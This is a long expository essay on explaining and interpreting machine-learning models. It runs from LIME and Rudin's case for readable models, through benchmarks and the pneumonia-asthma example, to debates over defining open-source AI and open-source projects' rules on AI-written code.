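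In a well-known experiment on such explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf and no husky in its 20 training photographs stood in snow, so it learned to recognise snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without explanations and then with LIME's, which highlighted the background. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group, so some students may have changed their minds simply because they saw the predictions a second time.

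Explanations also helped people without technical training choose between classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two that sorted texts into Christianity and atheism. The first was more accurate on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online were generally good at picking the second, which was more accurate on the web pages, when they could see which words each classifier relied on.

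In both experiments, the explanation revealed something obviously irrelevant. A wrong answer is harder to catch when its explanation looks sensible. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people solve problems with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, and their results were no better than with the AI's advice alone. Krishna and colleagues also cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which supposedly readable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes.

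Martens and colleagues warn of the same danger in medicine, though they ran no experiment of their own. A doctor may follow bad advice because the explanation fits what the doctor already believes, even if the model based the advice on something else. At the discount office, a clerk who reads "income too high" next to a refusal has little reason to look further.

### What an imperfect explanation is good for

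Defenders of these methods can point to how people mostly use them. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. The main users of explanations were engineers looking for faults in models they had built. Few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by the decisions. The most common explanations were scores for the importance of inputs, and Shapley's formula was the most common way to calculate them.

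An engineer can tolerate an unreliable explanation because it is only a lead to follow up. According to LIME, the first of the two text classifiers relied on the word "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues could check this in the training data, where the word appeared in 22% of the texts, and 99% of those were about atheism. They then asked people recruited online to mark words that the classifier shouldn't use. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, which took each participant an average of 3.6 minutes per round, the classifier did much better on the new web pages. An explanation that pointed to the wrong word would have wasted only a few minutes. Günther and colleagues also accept that explanations are useful for finding faults.

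Counterfactuals are easy to check too. The office can run the model on Marta's form with an income of 16,700 euros and confirm that the answer is yes. If the office promises to keep the same model for a year, she can plan around that figure. A counterfactual is more useful to her than a list of credits, and it works for an opaque network as well as for the scorer.

The explanation omits Marta's best ground for complaint, which is that the scorer raised her limit by only 750 euros for her pension, when the old rules allowed 2,000. An auditor could discover this by varying the income on her form. The decision changes at 16,750 euros with the pension and at 16,000 without it. Because the scorer is a weighted sum, the same 750 euros applies to every household. With an opaque network, the auditor would learn only how much a pension raises Marta's limit, and would have to repeat the test for the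 next applicant.

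## Models simple enough to read

An organisation that can read its model doesn't need a second program to explain it. Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for choosing such models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. If an explanation always matched the model, people could use the explanation and throw the model away.
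2. If it sometimes fails to match, people can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model either.
3. For many high-stakes decisions, a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. Those decisions should therefore use readable models.

### Points, rules and curves

A *point score* gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. Suppose the discount office wants to predict which households will fall behind with their electricity bills next winter, so that it can offer help early. In its (invented) files, 100 of the 900 households that had paid every bill later fell behind, which is odds of 1 to 8. Of the 200 households that had missed a payment, 100 fell behind, which is odds of 1 to 1. A missed payment therefore multiplies the odds by eight, or doubles them three times. If each doubling is worth one point, a missed payment is worth 3. The office does the same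 for three other facts:

| Fact about the household | Odds multiplied by | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment last year | 8 | 3 |
| Income under 12,000 euros | 4 | 2 |
| Electric heating | 2 | 1 |
| Pays by direct debit | 1/2 | −1 |

If none of these facts apply to a household, its odds are 1 to 16. Totals of 2, 3 and 4 points mean probabilities of 20%, 33% and 50%. Marta gets 3 points for missing a payment last year, 1 for heating with electricity and −1 for paying by direct debit. Her income is too high for the other 2 points, so her total is 3 and her probability is 33%.

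If the office offers help at 4 points or more, Marta gets none, and she can work out that cancelling her direct debit would qualify her. Companies sometimes defend secret models by arguing that people would exploit published ones, but Rudin replies that a model people can exploit was probably badly designed. Here the office can see the problem before it uses the score, and can drop the line about direct debit.

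Counting each fact separately exaggerates the effect of facts that tend to occur together, such as low income and missed payments. Logistic regression avoids this by setting all the weights at once, but it produces weights like 2.83, and rounding them tends to make the score less accurate. The program RiskSLIM searches directly for whole-number weights between −10 and 10, minimising the score's average error on past cases plus a penalty for every fact that gets points. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

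A *rule list* checks conditions in order and stops at the first that applies, like line 1 of the discount program. CORELS, a program that Rudin helped to develop, learns such lists from data by minimising

share of cases wrong + λ × number of rules

With the penalty for each rule (λ) set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. It can also prove that no other list it could have built has a better combined score for errors and length. Older methods add one condition at a time and may use 200 conditions when five would be enough.

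An *additive model* is a sum of functions of one input each (*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, 2026), so each input's effect can be drawn as a curve. The office's four-number scorer is the special case in which every curve is a straight line, which is why it couldn't reproduce line 1 of the rules. Without that restriction, an additive model can reproduce all six rules. Its curve for household size rises by 4,000 euros per member up to four members, then jumps at five by more than any income in the files. It also has a step of 2,000 euros for a pension and a straight line for income.

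An additive model couldn't reproduce a pension allowance that applied only to people living alone, because the allowance would depend on two inputs at once. Some additive models therefore include a few graphs that each combine two inputs.

### When an imperfect explanation is good enough

Rudin's first step is right about understandable explanations that cover the whole model. If one page gave the correct result for every household, the office could use that page instead of the model. But an explanation can match the model without covering all of it, as a correct statement of Marta's income limit does. Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023), in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, add that a partial explanation can be better than a complete one, because a complete one may be so long that a fault in the model is hard to find.

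The second step is too strict. Rudin's example is an explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases and is therefore wrong in the other 10%. But people rely on many tools with a known error rate, including the models themselves. The office can also run the network and its simplified stand-in on every application and withhold the explanation wherever the two disagree.

This check covers only the outputs, though, and two models can give the same output for different reasons. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race at all, because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data. A stand-in could then predict the scores well and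 still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them. So measuring the error rate on outputs does little to show whether the reasons in a refusal letter are true.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) tests explanations by turning them into a predictor and measuring its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. An opaque model scored 0.917, an additive model 0.900, and a predictor built from SHAP explanations of the opaque model 0.895. The paper concludes that an opaque model with explanations works well, since it is more accurate than the additive model and its explanations are nearly as informative.

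The same figures also support Rudin's argument. Out of 1,000 pairs of cases, the opaque model ranks 83 wrongly and the additive model 100. An organisation that accepted those 17 extra mistakes would get reasons that exactly match what the model computed.

### Three rules against COMPAS

The claim that readable models are about as accurate carries most of the argument. Rudin's main evidence is a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

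1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but on these records it wrongly flagged people and missed people at rates similar to the list's. The list also leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three.

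However, a model doesn't have to be very accurate to match COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time in the same county. Experts designed COMPAS, so it isn't an opaque trained model, and Rudin thinks people could probably read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that the courts gained no accuracy from a secret score with 130 inputs, but not how a readable model compares with a large neural network.

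Being readable doesn't make the list fair either. It predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man with a clean record. In 1928, an American parole score gave people points for being a "recent immigrant". In both cases, anyone can find the problem by reading the model.

A better test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model of who would default on a loan and then explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which was as accurate as the opaque ones and won a prize.

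### Why a simple model can do as well

Rudin explains results like these using the *Rashomon set*, the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best available. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can read.

Noise in the data makes the set larger. Two households may fill in identical forms, and one of them falls behind because its boiler breaks. Any model that uses only the forms must give both households the same prediction, however complex it is. Limited data has a similar effect. If two models get 80% and 79% of 1,000 test cases right, the test usually can't show which is better, because chance alone can shift each figure by about 2.5 points.

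Crook and colleagues object that Rudin had not shown that these sets are usually large or that large ones contain simple models. Even when a simple model exists, finding it may take too long. Rudin has since answered part of this. She says in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), that she and her collaborators have proved, under very general conditions, that simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. The proofs don't help where there is little noise.

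A large Rashomon set also makes any single readable model less informative about the world, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs. The income curve shows how the office's chosen model treats income, but an equally accurate model might treat it differently.

### What the benchmarks show

Broader tests are less favourable to readable models than Rudin's examples. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 tables of real data, chosen by hand from 1,053. It rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model with a 400-point lead should win ten comparisons out of eleven. The last column of the table below shows how much lower, on average, the error of the best model for each dataset was than that of the model listed.

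| Model | Elo | Best model's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network, several versions combined) | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine (additive) | 1,236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 1,150 | 15.9% |
| Weighted sum | 882 | 31.4% |

The additive model did better than the random forest, which people can't read, but by its rating it should lose to the top neural network in about 87% of comparisons. Elo ratings ignore the size of each win, so the last column is more useful for judging how much worse the additive model is. If the additive model ranks 100 pairs in 1,000 wrongly, a model with 15% less error would rank 85 wrongly. An office may accept that difference when sending letters about help with bills, but a hospital predicting deaths may not.

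The gap has probably grown since then. The best models for tables are now neural networks that developers train in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. The user supplies old cases along with the new one, and the network makes a prediction without further training. *Thinking in Depth* (2026) ranks 37 methods on the same 51 datasets, and such networks take the first eight places. The leader, TabFM, has 1,883 points, against 1,558 for the RealMLP combination that led in 2025 and 997 for a tuned weighted sum. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that their own network of this kind has 1,676 points and ranks only eleventh of 99. The ranking in *Thinking in Depth* doesn't include the Explainable Boosting Machine, so it doesn't give the current gap for additive models. Still, Rudin's claim that the difference is often insignificant is harder to defend now than it was in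 2018.

Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression trailed XGBoost, an opaque combination of decision trees, by only 0.015 (0.701 against 0.716). On another it scored 0.358 against 0.974, although a single decision tree reached 0.932. Even with the better of these two simple models chosen for each dataset, the largest gap was 0.448 against 0.638.

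An organisation has to try several readable models before concluding that none is good enough. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such models on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, additive models and searches for a short formula usually came first. For yes-or-no questions, no ranking held across datasets, and a dataset's properties didn't reveal which model would suit it.

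Rudin objects to benchmarks in general because they keep the data fixed. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the choice of method changed accuracy by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the simple models found mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy much more. Erickson and colleagues accept that reworking the inputs could change their rankings. But Crook and colleagues reply that a fair comparison would put as much expert effort into the opaque model. An opaque model can also use the data once the engineers have corrected it.

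Opaque networks may help to produce readable models. GAMformer, a pretrained network from 2024, takes a table of data and produces the curves of an additive model. People can check the curves without understanding the network, because the predictions come from the curves alone.

### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known example of what a readable model can reveal comes from medicine. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another program learned readable rules from the same data, one of which was that asthma lowered the risk of death.

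The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. Using this pattern to send them home would have taken away the care that kept them alive. Suppose 20 in 100 patients with asthma would die without intensive care, 5 in 100 die with it, and 11 in 100 other patients die. The hospital records show only the 5 and the 11, so the model rates asthma patients as safe to send home, even though 20 in 100 would die there.

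The researchers could have deleted the asthma rule. They decided not to use the neural network because it had presumably learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what other patterns like it the network had learned.

In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model that included some two-input graphs to records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also got care sooner. Doctors could examine each graph and correct or remove any that would be dangerous. The additive model was no less accurate than a random forest, with an AUC of 0.857 compared with 0.846.

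An auditor could also have found the asthma pattern in the neural network by changing only the asthma entry on many patients' records. This is quick when there are only a few dozen inputs. Finding a pattern that depends on a combination of inputs is harder, and so is removing a pattern from a network without changing anything else. The additive model made both jobs easier, but doctors still had to recognise that the asthma graph reflected treatment and not biology.

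### Language, images and open-ended work

No readable model comes close to the best opaque ones at translating a text, writing a program or holding a conversation. People can't list the features these tasks depend on. Crook and colleagues point out that researchers spent decades designing features by hand for language and images, but networks that learned their own did far better. Even when people know that a feature matters, such as the shape of a cat's ear, they often can't describe it in terms of pixels.

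Image labels also contain little of the noise that can let simple models match complex ones. People nearly always agree on whether a photograph shows a cat, so a complex model has plenty of real detail to learn. Rudin accepts opaque models where mistakes matter little or where a person can correct the output, such as the outline of an organ on a scan. She told AIhub that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what that would mean.

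Rudin and her colleagues built a partly readable network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures. It might match the head to one sparrow's and the throat to another's, and it then adds up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. The sum is readable, but an opaque network still calculates the similarities. A user can see that the model matched two throats, but not whether this was because of their colour, their texture or the lighting.

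### When a simple model is hard to read

A model of a readable type can still be too large to read. Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, which is more than the four in the office's score. A weighted sum for sorting letters might have 5,000 weights, one for each word. At ten seconds per weight, reading them all would take about 14 hours, and by the end the reader would have forgotten the first ones.

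Individual weights can also mislead. Suppose two inputs are last month's and this month's electricity bills, which are nearly always the same. Weights of 5 and −4 then give almost the same results as weights of 1 and 0. Someone who reads only the −4 will conclude that a high bill lowers the score.

Rudin argues that even a long model's decisions can have short explanations. A lender's model might contain hundreds of separate grounds for refusal, each with two or three conditions. An applicant who meets one of them needs to see only that one, because it is sufficient for refusal. That may be enough for the applicant, but an engineer who wants to change the model still has to understand how the hundreds of grounds overlap.

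Being able to read a small model doesn't always help people notice its mistakes. In experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum. Some saw its weights and others saw only its result. People shown the weights of a two-input model were better at predicting its estimates. But when the model badly overpriced an unusual flat, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

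The pneumonia case was different because specialists had time to examine the whole model before anyone used it. A readable model is probably more useful at that stage than later, when a clerk has a few minutes for each case.

### A duty to use readable models

In November 2026, the journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril proposed that the law should require readable models, at least where they perform as well as opaque ones. Guillaud (2026), in *Interprétable plutôt qu’explicable*, quotes both the proposal and the commercial obstacle that nobody will pay for a short list of conditions people can apply in their heads. In 2018, Rudin had suggested a similar duty for certain high-stakes decisions. She thought a developer could be paid once for a readable model and then release it to the public.

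Such a law would have to define equal performance. An AUC of 0.900 is not equal to 0.917, but a company could exploit a strict definition by finding some measure on which its opaque model was slightly ahead. Someone would also have to look for a readable model that performs equally well. The seller has little reason to look hard, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such model exists.

In *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt proposes giving hospitals both models when their accuracy differs. Rudin's weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were on the same task. A seller would then have to disclose, for example, that its model ranks only 17 more pairs in 1,000 correctly than a readable one, and buyers could decide whether that gain was worth giving up a model they could read.

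## Who needs exact understanding, and what open source gives them

Whether a readable model is worth 17 extra mistakes in 1,000 depends on who will read it. If Marta gets one true sentence about why the discount office's program refused her, she doesn't need to study the program, but that sentence won't help the programmer who has to change it next month.

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, takes up the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque only to a particular person at a particular time, if that person doesn't know everything about it that matters. What matters depends on why the person wants an explanation. Calling a system "explainable" therefore means little without saying to whom and for what purpose.

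### Six roles or five

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles people can have in relation to a trained model. At the discount office, the *creators* are the people who built or own the scorer. The clerk who types in Marta's form is an *operator*, and the official who uses the result to decide is an *executor*. Marta is a *decision-subject*. The past applicants whose files trained the scorer are *data-subjects*, and anyone who audits or investigates it is an *examiner*. One person can have several roles, and it isn't always clear who has which. Tomsett and colleagues debated, for example, whether the executor in a hospital is the doctor who recommends a treatment or the patient who accepts it.

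Zednik applies these roles to a bank's program for judging loan risk. A teller has to know what goes in and what comes out, because a birth date typed in the wrong order gives a meaningless result. A back-office official has to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An examiner has to find out whether the program treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. According to Zednik, the official, the examiner and the applicant all want to know why the program behaves as it does, and the answer lies in the world it learned from rather than in its internal workings. Creators, by contrast, need to know how it computes the result.

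Creel's example of arrest records supports this view, since the bias came from policing and nobody could have found it by reading the code. But examiners often have to inspect the program as well. Reading it would expose, for example, the disguised models that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, use five classes: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. Deployers, such as a hospital manager who chooses a diagnosis system for the staff, have no separate role among Tomsett and colleagues' six, although they decide whether a system is used at all. The five classes leave out data-subjects, the people whose data was used to train the system. Tomsett and colleagues point out that if the office deletes a past applicant's record at her request, a neural network trained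 on it behaves exactly as before until someone retrains it.

Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications and collected 29 things that people might want from explanations. Developers want to find bugs, for example, and regulators want to know who is to blame for a mistake. Most of the publications claimed that explanations help with such things without testing it. An explanation can also reveal a problem without fixing it. It might show Marta that the scorer is unfair to pensioners, but it wouldn't make the scorer any fairer.

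*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that lists like these confuse what people know with what they need. They tend to assign the most detailed tools to developers because developers are experts, but an auditor with much less training may need the same detail. They also treat roles as rather fixed, although someone who uses an open-source program can become its maintainer when it breaks.

### What each person has to find out

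It is more useful to start from the question a person has to answer. The table below lists seven such questions and the kind of transparency that would answer each.

| Person | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | What else will happen if this line changes? | Disclosure, traceability and comprehension |
| Security auditor | Can any input make the system do harm? | Disclosure, plus verification where a proof is possible |
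| Safety certifier | Does the system always stay within a stated limit? | Verification |
| Operator | When is the output likely to be wrong? | Comprehension |
| Affected person | Which facts and rules led to this decision? | Traceability |
| Court | Did the system treat this case as the law requires? | Traceability, plus disclosure to experts if someone disputes the record |
| Casual user | Does it work well enough? | None of the four |

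An operator can learn to predict a system by using it for years, without seeing the code. A certifier who has a proof that the system stays within a stated limit doesn't have to predict every output, though somebody must judge whether that limit is the right one. A person who asks a chatbot for a soup recipe can judge the recipe by tasting the soup.

Courts and other examiners look at past decisions, so they also need the system to respond as it would have at the time, as Tomsett and colleagues note. If the office refused Marta in January and retrained its network in March, running her form through it in June may give a different answer and won't show what happened in January. The office therefore has to keep old versions of the network, while for the six rules it only needs a dated copy of one page.

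Of the seven people, only the maintainer routinely needs full transparency. The discount program may have two maintainers, so the office could give them what they need without publishing anything.

### Who gets explanations in practice

Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations mostly served engineers. In the first of their two sets of interviews, about 20 data scientists whose teams didn't use explanation tools described what they would want them for. Many hoped to find out why a model did badly on certain inputs, and those in finance also had to get every model past an internal audit.

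The second set of conversations, each lasting half an hour to two hours, covered about 30 people at some 20 organisations. Roughly half were researchers or engineers and a third were executives. The paper lists eight systems with explanations in use. Five provided explanations to engineers and three to staff such as loan officers and content moderators, but none provided them to the people whose loans or reviews were being assessed.

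The interviews also suggest why. Explanations often clashed with what specialists believed, partly because the models had picked up accidental patterns. Some took too long to compute when a customer was waiting, and some could have leaked private training data. At times, explaining a model had become a formality. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so the average company probably did no better.

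A newer survey by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gives a slightly different picture. It asked 34 people who had used after-the-fact methods whom the explanations were for, and allowed several answers. Machine-learning specialists were mentioned 21 times, experts in other fields 17 times and non-experts 10 times. But seven in ten respondents were academics, so the comparison with companies in 2020 is loose. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations as a goal. Fifteen said they had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users, and the same number said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality.

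The survey also reached nine people who used only readable models, and seven of them said this had helped significantly, compared with 15 of the 34. But nine people is a tiny sample, and people who choose readable models are likely to think well of them. Still, in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) found similar discontent with explanations of opaque models. They interviewed 15 people about language-processing software, and 73% were dissatisfied with the explanation methods they had.

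Affected people mostly need to see how stated rules led to their own result. None of these methods can show that for an opaque model, however well the explanation is presented, because the model has no stated rules.

### Changing a line of someone else's program

The need for exact understanding is clearest in open-source software, because its licence allows anyone to maintain it. People may use the program for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without their changes. To study or modify it, they need the *source code*, the text that programmers write. Computers usually run a compiled version, which people can barely read.

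Anyone who changes a line of code has to know what it does, because the change may affect what happens elsewhere in the program. If a programmer deletes "and stop" from line 1 of the discount program because the words seem unnecessary once the discount is granted, the program continues to line 6 and refuses the family of five on 90,000 euros.

Something similar happened in 2006 at Debian, a version of Linux built by volunteers. A Debian maintainer wanted to stop a memory-checking tool's warnings about OpenSSL, the encryption library that later contained Heartbleed. The warnings led to two identical lines in different places, and the maintainer disabled both. Disabling one did almost no harm, but the other mixed random data into the generator that produces secret keys. Without it, the generator's output varied only with the number the computer gives to each running program, which had at most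 32,768 values. At one key per second, an attacker could have generated every possible key of a given kind in about nine hours. Debian didn't correct the mistake until May 2008.

The maintainer had the complete source code and the right to change it, and had asked about the lines on an OpenSSL mailing list. Publishing code doesn't ensure that people understand it, as the flaws that survived for years in public code also show. But because the code was public, other people could later work out exactly which line had mattered and restore it.

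### What the source of a trained model is

The GNU General Public License, one of the most widely used free-software licences, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it" (quoted in an article on AI by All Things Open, which runs an open-source conference). In practice, this means the form that the program's own developers would open to change it. A company therefore cannot publish a compiled or deliberately scrambled program and call that the source.

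For the office's four-number scorer, they would open the weights. The weights of a readable model are its source code in nearly every way that matters. Raising the pension weight from 0.3 to 0.8 restores the old allowance of 2,000 euros, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

Nobody edits a large network this way, but its developers still tend to start from the weights when they change it. To make it treat pensioners better, they would train it further on a few thousand corrected cases, because retraining it from scratch would cost far more. For this kind of change, the preferred form is the weights and code that can train them, and the original data isn't needed.

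Other changes do require the training data. Suppose one clerk decided 3,000 of the office's 10,000 old cases and always ignored the pension supplement. If the office has the case files, it can leave out those 3,000 and retrain the network. With only the weights, it can train the network further on examples that count the supplement, but it can't remove what the network learned from that clerk's cases or find out what else it learned from them. The data is therefore the preferred form for making this change, and it is also where someone would look to learn why the network treats pensioners as it does.

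Training code alone can't reproduce a model, because it needs data to run and produces a different model from different data. But it records choices that the weights don't reveal, such as which files the developers filtered out before training.

So what the phrase refers to depends on the change someone wants to make. Programmers can read and edit an ordinary program's source code, then rebuild the program from it. For a trained model, these tasks are split among the weights, the code and the data, and reading any of them is a poor way to learn how a large network works. A person who has the weights, the code and all the data can modify the network in every way its developers can but, like them, may still be unable to predict the result.

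AI models are also harder to rebuild than ordinary software. Anyone can compile the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) from source and compare the result with the published version, which exposes many kinds of tampering. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that training is difficult to repeat reliably, even for a system's creators. An auditor who retrains a large model from its published data may get slightly different weights, and so can't easily tell whether the developers used something they didn't publish.

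### The definition of 2024

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the accepted definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. As the Open Source Initiative puts it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and must have the preferred form for modifying it. For a trained model, that form has three parts:

1. The parameters, meaning the weights and other settings.
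2. The complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
3. "Data information" that is detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

An *open-weight* model meets only the first requirement, and sometimes not even that, if its licence restricts what people may do with it.

The definition doesn't require the developer to publish all the training data. The Open Source Initiative gives the example of medical records, which a hospital may be allowed to train on but not to share. Copyright can also prevent sharing, and a work in the public domain in one country may still be protected in another. The Initiative argues that requiring all the data would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche. With a good description of those medical records, another hospital could instead assemble records with the same structure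 from its own patients.

The organisation's texts differ on how much data a developer must share. The definition requires a complete description of all the data, and lists of the data others can obtain and where to get it. The FAQ goes further and includes all legally shareable data in the preferred form. A developer who provided the full description and the lists, but none of the data, could meet the definition but perhaps not the standard in the FAQ.

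When volunteers tested the definition, five models or model families passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. The much better-known Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked required parts or had unsuitable licences. None of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's 2026 survey would have passed either.

With open weights, people can still run a model on their own machines and train it further on their own data, without depending on one company. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) accepts this but argues that nobody can fully study a model from its weights alone. It cites research in which new facts were inserted into the training data of OLMo, a language model from the American institute Ai2, to observe how the model memorised and forgot them. The researchers could do this only because Ai2 had released the data and copies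 of the model from different stages of training.

That is a fair example, but weights alone support more study than it suggests. The November 2026 work on neurons used models from Alibaba and Meta whose weights are public, and it showed what many neurons respond to. How a neuron developed is a separate question. Someone who wants to know why a model has a neuron for both Colorado and tornadoes would do well to start with the texts the model learned from.

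### Objections to the definition

FOSS Force (2025), a news site about free software, lists critics' three main complaints about the definition: it doesn't require open training data, "open source" should never apply to AI, and stretching the term would make it useless. A year after its release, the definition still hadn't convinced Amanda Brock or Bruce Perens, two prominent figures in open source. Perens wrote the original definition for software. *The Missing Third Leg*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's own forum, argued that without the data, people get at best part of the freedom to use and share a model, and no real freedom to study or modify it.

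The All Things Open article replies that describing the data is the same approach that the GNU licence takes. This comparison is weak because the licence requires the source code itself, and a careful description from which a skilled person might write equivalent code would not satisfy it.

A description can nevertheless be more informative than the data. A good account of how hospitals treated pneumonia patients would have explained the misleading asthma pattern, while the table of patients and outcomes would not. At the discount office, the data is more informative, because the description "cases decided by clerks" would be accurate but would hide the overlooked pension supplements.

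The Free Software Foundation, which first formulated the four freedoms, took a stricter position in October 2024. It held that a machine-learning application is free only if the training data and the scripts that process it are free. It said that a medical diagnostic system whose developers can't release patients' records would count as non-free, but that using it might be ethically excusable. The two organisations therefore agree that there can be good reasons to withhold such data, but they disagree about whether a system should lose the label if its users then can't do everything its developers can. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, argued that same month that the new definition erodes the meaning of "open source".

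The dispute had practical consequences at Debian, because its main collection accepts only free software. Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, had for years used the name "ToxicCandy" for models released under a free licence without their training data. In 2025 Zhou proposed a project-wide vote to declare that such models don't meet Debian's guidelines. Other developers pointed out that a strict rule might force out some programs already in the collection that have trained components, such as text recognition. Many also wanted more time to work out alternatives, and Zhou withdrew the proposal in May, before the vote.

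The Open Source Initiative has kept the definition under review without replacing it. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* reports that speakers at a 2025 conference presented recommendations to the Initiative's board for an updated version. In October 2026 the Initiative held the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future, according to its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026). On 1 December, the website carrying the Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) still listed version 1.0. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* had offered a separate framework in August and treated what openness requires as unsettled.

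For understanding a model, which parts are released matters more than whether the release is called open source. With the weights, code and data, an auditor can investigate questions that can't be answered from the weights alone. Releasing all three doesn't make an opaque model readable, and neither definition states that it does.

### Code that nobody has read

AI has also changed how people contribute to ordinary open-source programs. AI-written code is still rule-based, and a person can read it line by line. But contributors may submit it without doing so, which is a problem for maintainers.

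Some projects refused such code altogether. Gentoo, another version of Linux, banned it in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. In June 2025, the developers of QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, decided to decline any contribution that they believed contained AI-generated material. They did so because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit the code under its licence, and the developers didn't see how anyone could certify this for the output of a model trained on code under many different licences. The Zig programming language project also adopted a strict ban, which extends to bug reports and comments.

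Other projects allow AI tools but hold a person responsible:

- Fedora, also a version of Linux, approved a policy in October 2025 that makes contributors accountable for whatever they submit and asks them to disclose significant help from AI.
- The reviewers of add-ons for GNOME, a desktop for Linux, wrote in December 2025 that developers should be able to justify and explain their code. They reject submissions with signs of careless AI use, such as calls to functions that don't exist.
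- LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted a rule in January 2026 that contributors must read and review everything an AI wrote before asking anyone else to, and should be able to answer questions about it.
- The Linux kernel's guidance lets only a human sign the statement that vouches for a contribution. The contributor names the AI tool on a separate line.

LLVM's main reason is to protect its reviewers' time. An AI can write 1,000 lines in a few minutes, and a reviewer who gets through 300 lines an hour needs more than three hours to check them. If the contributor hasn't read the code, the reviewer has to do all the work of understanding it. LLVM also keeps AI away from the small tasks it sets aside for beginners, because those tasks are meant to teach people how the code works. A project that let AI do all of them might save some time now but have fewer people later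 who could safely change the code.

The legal argument and the argument from understanding lead to different rules. QEMU's legal concern applies even to flawless code that everyone understands, and it would disappear if the law became clear. LLVM's concern about understanding would remain, but a contributor can address it by studying the code. LLVM's concern also better fits the Debian case, in which a person made a harmful change without AI.

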